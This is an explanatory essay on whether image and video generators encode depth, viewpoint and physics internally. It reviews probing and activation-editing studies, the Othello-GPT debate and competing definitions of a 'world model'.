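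Ding trained linear readouts on views from six circular camera paths and tested them on new scenes viewed from four elliptical paths, parts of which were far from any training camera. For comparison, Ding also gave a small neural network measurements of the spheres and shadows instead of a model's activations. Near the training cameras, this network erred by 2.4 degrees, which was as accurate as the readouts from most of the models. Farther away, its error rose to 63 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. At that distance, the readouts from seven of the eight models stayed within about 8 degrees, and the readout from the eighth, Stable Diffusion 3, erred by 22.

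So in seven models, the activations encode viewing direction in a form that generalizes to new camera positions better than those measurements do. One of the seven is Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the version Chen and colleagues probed, where the errors were 2.1 degrees near the training cameras and 7.7 degrees farther out. Chen and colleagues drew their training and test images from the same pool, so their scores don't show which of these two possibilities holds for depth.

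However, when Ding replaced the spheres with cylinders, the error for PixArt-α, a transformer-based image generator, rose to 68 degrees outside the training range. The top of a cylinder looks different depending on the camera's height as well as its direction, and every view outside the range was from an unfamiliar height. With scanned household objects, PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3 did worse than guessing outside the range, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 was off by only about 14 degrees.

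Ding then asked whether PixArt-α uses the information. The model has 28 blocks of layers, numbered 0 to 27. At block 6, the difference between the two spheres' activations traces a rough circle as the camera moves around the scene, and the circle lies in nearly the same plane for every scene with spheres. Ding edited the activations within this plane at the spheres' positions, then measured how well linear decoders fitted on unedited activations could still recover the viewing direction from later blocks.

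| Edit at block 6 | Error at block 7 | Error at last block | Change in noise prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7° | 7.1° | 0 |
| Remove the probed plane | 36.6° | 13.1° | 3.75 |
| Remove six other directions with at least as much variance | 8.8° | 8.2° | 14.28 |
| Remove a random plane | 7.0° | 7.0° | 0.68 |
| Turn the probed plane by 180° | 95.2° | 28.8° | 2.61 |
| Apply a shift of equal size in a random plane | 27.1° | 11.0° | 1.71 |

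Removing the probed plane damaged viewing direction far more than removing six other directions did, even though removing those six changed the model's noise prediction almost four times as much, so general disruption can't explain the difference. Ding took the readings after further blocks had processed the edited activations, so the result also shows something Sanghavi's did not, that later blocks get much of their information about direction through this plane. The last row shows that a random shift of equal size also raised the error, from 7 degrees to 27, which is a reason for caution about Chen and colleagues' study.

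A model can carry information forward without that information controlling the picture. Ding converted 16 finished renders back into noisy latents, regenerated them without any edit, and kept the eight that came out faithfully. Ding then regenerated these eight, setting the plane in blocks 2 to 12 at every denoising step to the values for a view turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The spheres' material, the shadows and the floor texture changed, but the view turned by at most 7 degrees, and by less than 2 on average.

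A second attempt adjusted the latent using the gradient of a readout of viewing direction. At one setting, the readout came within 10 degrees of the requested direction, but the generated view stayed the same and only the colour of the spheres changed. An edit can thus change a probe's readout as intended without changing the property in the picture, which makes it more impressive that Chen and colleagues' edits did move objects.

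### Moving an object and turning a camera

The two results don't contradict each other, because the edits covered different amounts of the picture. Chen and colleagues gave the probe a target for the whole frame, so their edits could specify at every position whether the object should be there or the background should return. Ding edited only the positions inside the two spheres, while most of the evidence for a viewpoint is in the floor, the shadows and the background. In the gradient experiment, the spheres made up 5% of the latent but received 42% of the gradient, so repainting them was the easiest way to change the probe's reading.

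Turning a camera also takes more coordination than moving an object. To move a motorbike, the network has to draw it in one region and fill in the road where it used to be. Turning the view by 90 degrees around two spheres means changing their relative sizes, both shadows and the lines of the floor consistently. The networks and starting points differed too. Ding began from latents recovered from finished renders, and Chen and colleagues began from fresh noise. Nobody has edited viewing direction across the whole frame to tell these explanations apart.

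Chen and colleagues' main depth edits slide an existing depth map across the frame, which is more like moving an object than turning the camera. A harder test would keep two objects' outlines in place and swap which one is nearer. The network would then have to change overlap, focus and shadows to match, and how often it did so would measure control over depth itself.

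## Whether depth inside an image generator amounts to a world model

Chen and colleagues present their results as further evidence "that neural networks learn to create world models". Whether the results are such evidence depends on how "world model" is defined, and some definitions are much stricter than others. The three researchers took the term from a debate about language models, to which Viégas and Wattenberg had already contributed with Othello-GPT.

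### Surface statistics and Othello

A language model learns by guessing the next word. Kenneth Li's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023) describes two ways it might succeed. It might memorise surface statistics, a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process that produced the text, or it might build an internal model of that process.

Li and colleagues tested this on the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs. They trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4", without giving it the rules or a board. Its moves were illegal 0.01% of the time. They then trained a small nonlinear probe for each square to read the board from the network's activations. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. When they edited the activations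 to flip a disc, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, with an average error of 0.12 squares. The edits worked equally well for boards that no sequence of moves can produce, which is hard to explain by correlations among moves.

The depth study follows the same plan, but depth is only a small part of what a network needs to draw a hotel room. The board, by contrast, contains everything in the list of moves that matters for predicting the next one, as Li notes.

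The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was at first unimpressed. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), she points out that a nonlinear probe might work out the Othello board by itself from a compressed copy of the moves. Neel Nanda, a researcher now at Google DeepMind, found that linear probes reach 99.5% accuracy if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Mitchell and her collaborators tried to disprove this and failed. Chen and colleagues' probes were linear from the start, so the original objection does not apply to them.

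Students mentored by Nanda raised another doubt when they found that Othello-GPT seems to compute the board from many small local rules. For example, one neuron's rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 become "yours". Some rules contradict each other, but together they almost always give the right board. The students called this a "bag of heuristics". Mitchell thinks such a collection would not adapt to a 10 × 10 board, and concludes that there is still no strong evidence for abstract world models in language models.

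Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found a network that scored well on a linear probe but had an incoherent world model. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The network trained on shortest routes chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and the probe identified its current intersection correctly in 91% of cases. But two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, and the network's precision on a test of this was only 0.10. When the researchers forced a random detour at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with detours at 10% of turns it fell to 8%.

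A network trained on random walks did much better, and 97% of its routes were still valid when half its turns were random detours. Yet the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes had flyovers that don't exist and streets running in impossible directions.

For an image generator, the nearest equivalent of reaching one intersection by two routes would be drawing one room from two viewpoints. Each picture in Chen and colleagues' study shows a different scene from a single viewpoint, so their probe scores don't measure whether the model keeps a scene consistent between viewpoints.

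### What "world model" can mean

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), Mitchell collects several definitions of a world model. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting, a world model takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. Stable Diffusion does not do this, because it has no actions and no time passes in the scene between its denoising steps, which are stages in making a picture.

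A second definition requires representations that preserve the causal structure of the environment, as far as the system's tasks need it. In a picture, for example, moving a lamp should move the shadows. Chen and colleagues found a hint of this in a few examples, where a copied object became blurrier as they pushed it back. Ding's edits of viewing direction are evidence against it, because they repainted the spheres without turning the view.

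The third definition is the only one the depth study might meet. It requires representations that preserve structure and guide behaviour. For depth, preserving structure means that the probe's readings rank surfaces by distance, with higher readings for nearer surfaces. But the full definition is stricter, because it covers real-world processes as well as entities and relations, and a depth map contains no processes.

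Mitchell also describes a spectrum proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. It runs from a look-up table through a map and an orrery (a moving model of the solar system) to a full simulator. Depth in Stable Diffusion is at the map level. A user could read from it whether the bed is nearer than the window, but not what lies behind the bed or what would happen if it were pushed.

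### The argument from depth

Put as premises, the case for a world model in this modest sense runs:

1. Depth is a property of a scene and not a statistic of pixels.
2. Stable Diffusion's activations encode depth.
3. The network uses this encoding to make the picture.
4. A structure-preserving representation of a scene that guides behaviour is a world model.

The probes are good evidence that the model encodes depth. The evidence that it uses this information is good for layout but weaker for distance. The last premise defines "world model", so anyone who rejects it is asking about a different sense of the term. The remaining premise, that depth is more than a pixel statistic, is weaker than it looks.

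MiDaS computes its depth map from a flat image alone, so every label the depth probe learned from is a complicated function of the pixels. Similarly, the list of moves in an Othello game determines the board. The distinction between "surface" and "world" therefore can't depend on whether a property can be calculated from the data.

A defender can reject this objection because people also get much of their sense of depth from flat images on the retina, and nobody concludes that they perceive only retinal statistics. Depth is a useful abstraction because one number helps explain how large, sharp and pale an object looks and what it hides. A representation of depth meets the third definition if later layers rely on it.

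I would expect most readers to accept that reply, but it assumes that the network has one number. A linear probe adds things up, and it might be adding up separate cues:

reading = w₁ × blur + w₂ × height in the frame + w₃ × haze

This sum could track depth closely even if no part of the network combined the cues. That would be the image version of the bag of heuristics. Editing doesn't settle the matter either, because an edit that changes the sum changes all the cues at once, and the object would look farther, blurrier and paler whether or not the network combines them. Pictures in which the cues conflict, such as one of a blurred flower close to the lens with sharp mountains behind it, would be more informative. Chen and colleagues report averages over all their test images, which don't separate such cases.

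Salience is weaker evidence for a world model than depth is. TRACER marks the object that stands out to human viewers. That object's outline is a fact about the scene, but which object stands out depends on people's attention and on where photographers point and focus their cameras. This matters because the study's clearest edits targeted the salience mask rather than depth.

### Whether the representation can be wrong

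The philosopher Raphaël Millière, who discussed the study at length in a 2024 essay, proposes three criteria for representation. An internal state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. The study's probes and edits address the first two criteria. The third is harder to address because a generated picture has no real scene behind it that the network could misrepresent.

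One could instead compare the activations with the finished picture. If the probe reads a chair as near at step 5 and the chair ends up far away, the network may have misrepresented the chair's depth, but it may also have changed the layout after step 5, or the probe may have misread the activations. To attribute the error to the network, one would have to find cases where the probe's reading disagrees with the true depth order and the network's later behaviour follows that reading, for instance by drawing the wrong object in front.

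The question is easier to settle for real photographs, because the scenes they show have a true depth. Zhan and colleagues ran noised photographs through Stable Diffusion, and the same method would work on a photograph of a flat wall painted to look like a corridor. If the activations encoded a receding corridor, the encoded depth would simply be wrong. This result would still concern how the network processes a photograph, and it may not apply to how the network uses depth when generating an image from pure noise.

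### Faulty perspective in finished pictures

If image generators represent scenes, their pictures should obey the rules of perspective. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, found that pictures generated at the time often didn't. They trained three classifiers to tell generated images from real ones without seeing the pixels. One received the line segments in the image, another the outlines of objects and their shadows, and the third an estimate of how each pixel relates to the horizon and vanishing points. Their areas under the ROC curve ranged from 0.72 to 0.97 on images that a pixel-based classifier couldn't sort reliably, where guessing gives 0.5.

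A classifier can tell generated images from real ones without finding geometric errors, for example if generated rooms contain fewer straight lines. But Sarkar and colleagues also show generated images with mismatched shadows and vanishing points, and the parts of images that the classifiers responded to often contained such faults. They cite the depth study and conclude that generators cannot fully turn this kind of "understanding" into accurate geometry.

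The two findings are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the depth that Chen and colleagues probed is too weak to fix perspective. Take a camera with a focal length of 1, held level 1.5 metres above the ground, and let y be a pixel's height relative to the centre of the picture. For a level floor and for a ramp that rises 15 centimetres per metre, the inverse depths are

level floor: 1/Z = −y / 1.5

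ramp: 1/Z = −y / 1.5 + 0.1

The depth maps of the floor and the ramp differ only by a constant. MiDaS doesn't fix the zero point of its depth maps, so the two surfaces have the same relative depth over the same pixels. But lines running straight ahead should converge at y = 0 on the floor and at y = 0.15 on the ramp. A network could therefore represent relative depth perfectly and still draw the floorboards converging at the wrong height.

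Bhattad, who worked on the perspective study, concludes more broadly in *What Generative Visual Models Understand (and Don't) About the Physical World* (2025) that generators learn depth, surface direction and shading without supervision, but that this knowledge is insufficient. In Bhattad's view, they are good at local texture but have trouble making a whole scene consistent.

### Physics in video generators

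Video raises the same question in a harder form, since objects must also move correctly. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) filmed 66 physical events, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. They gave video generators the start of each event and compared the next five seconds they generated with the real footage, using a scale on which a second take of the same event scores 100%. The models were released in 2023 and 2024 and included Sora and Runway Gen 3. The best scored 29.5%, and how realistic a model's videos looked was unrelated to its score.

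Some of that gap may come from the test. Several models, Sora among them, received only one frame and a caption. Motamed and colleagues chose the frames with care, but a still image of a pendulum doesn't show which way it is swinging. A model also loses points if its continuation is physically possible but differs from what happened. Still, the gap is consistent with *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that scaling alone is not enough for video generators to uncover fundamental physical laws.

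The internals look much better. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, froze several video models and trained a shallow transformer on their activations to predict depth, camera position and the 3D coordinates of every visible point across four frames. They compared the generators with DINOv2, which sees each frame separately, with Fast3R, which learned from 3D data, and with V-JEPA, a video model from Meta that learns to predict missing parts of a video in an abstract representation instead of in pixels. These are the errors on videos of large, cluttered scenes:

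| Source of activations | Type of model | Depth error | 3D point error (× 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Image encoder | 0.534 | 2.814 |
| V-JEPA | Video encoder | 0.613 | 1.576 |
| CogVideoX | Video generator | 0.608 | 1.748 |
| WAN2.1-14B | Video generator | 0.323 | 1.051 |
| Fast3R | 3D model | 0.514 | 1.379 |

WAN2.1-14B beat even Fast3R, which was trained for 3D, except on a set of single-object videos, where Fast3R was slightly ahead but had trained on part of the set. The probe is far more powerful than a weighted sum, and its labels again came from another model. With DINOv2, any coordinates shared between frames had to come from the probe, so the DINOv2 results give some idea of how much the probe can do by itself.

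DINOv2 did better than V-JEPA on depth but far worse on 3D points. A network can therefore support good depth maps while encoding little about how different views of a scene fit together, which is also a reason to interpret the Stable Diffusion study cautiously.

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three video generators backwards from real clips, some of which showed physically impossible events such as an object vanishing. They then trained linear probes to classify the clips as possible or impossible. The probes averaged 81.27% on WAN-1.3B and 71.36% on a version of V-JEPA 2. A linear probe on the compressed latent that enters the generator did no better than chance, so Esmati and colleagues concluded that the generator itself constructs the signal.

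Ghorbani found that WAN's clean latent did contain the signal, although every linear readout of the latent itself stayed close to chance, including those that kept the order of the frames. When Ghorbani divided the frame into a 4 × 4 grid and took the absolute size of the change from each frame to the next, a linear readout picked the possible clip from a pair 78% of the time, or 80% with the original grid values added. One likely reason is that a vanishing object can push the latent values up or down depending on its colour, so the signed changes, unlike their sizes, cancel out across clips.

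The size of local changes between frames is a very clear example of a surface statistic, so some success at spotting impossible events is possible without understanding physics. But this statistic doesn't explain all of the success. Judging clips one at a time, Ghorbani's readout reached only 62%, well below Esmati and colleagues' 81%, although their figure also covers a second set of videos. The generator probably makes information about plausibility much easier to read out, even if it doesn't create that information.

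If a generator's activations distinguish possible from impossible events but its videos still break the laws of physics, the representation doesn't guide its behaviour well enough, which counts against its having a world model under the third definition. Esmati and colleagues added noise to individual blocks of layers and found that plausibility fell, but noise damages everything, and they measured the fall with their own probes. In WAN, noise did the most damage around blocks 3 to 5, while plausibility was easiest to read at block 22.

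### LeCun's case against generating pixels

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected when OpenAI presented Sora as a step towards simulators of the physical world. He replied that modelling the world for action by generating pixels is "wasteful and doomed to failure", as Futurism's *Sora Not Sorry* (2024) reported. According to The Decoder, his reason is that sensory input is continuous and has so many dimensions that the uncertainty in predicting it becomes too hard to handle. A pixel-generating model of a moving car would have to account for every leaf on the trees behind it. V-JEPA avoids this by predicting an abstract representation, which can omit the leaves.

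In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun describes world models as "mental models of how the world works" that a system can manipulate to plan. That is close to the reinforcement-learning definition, and finding depth in an image generator doesn't show whether the generator meets it. LeCun could accept every result in the depth study and still think that such a network is a poor basis for a robot.

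The probing results count against the stronger claim that training on pixels can't produce good representations of a scene. WAN2.1-14B beat V-JEPA on every measure of 3D that Huang and colleagues used, although CogVideoX, another generator, did worse than V-JEPA on 3D points. The claim that training on pixels is wasteful is harder to judge, because they didn't compare how much compute the models took to train. Stable Diffusion avoids part of the waste by working on a compressed latent, but its training loss still gives a patch of carpet the same weight as an equal-sized patch of the person standing on it.
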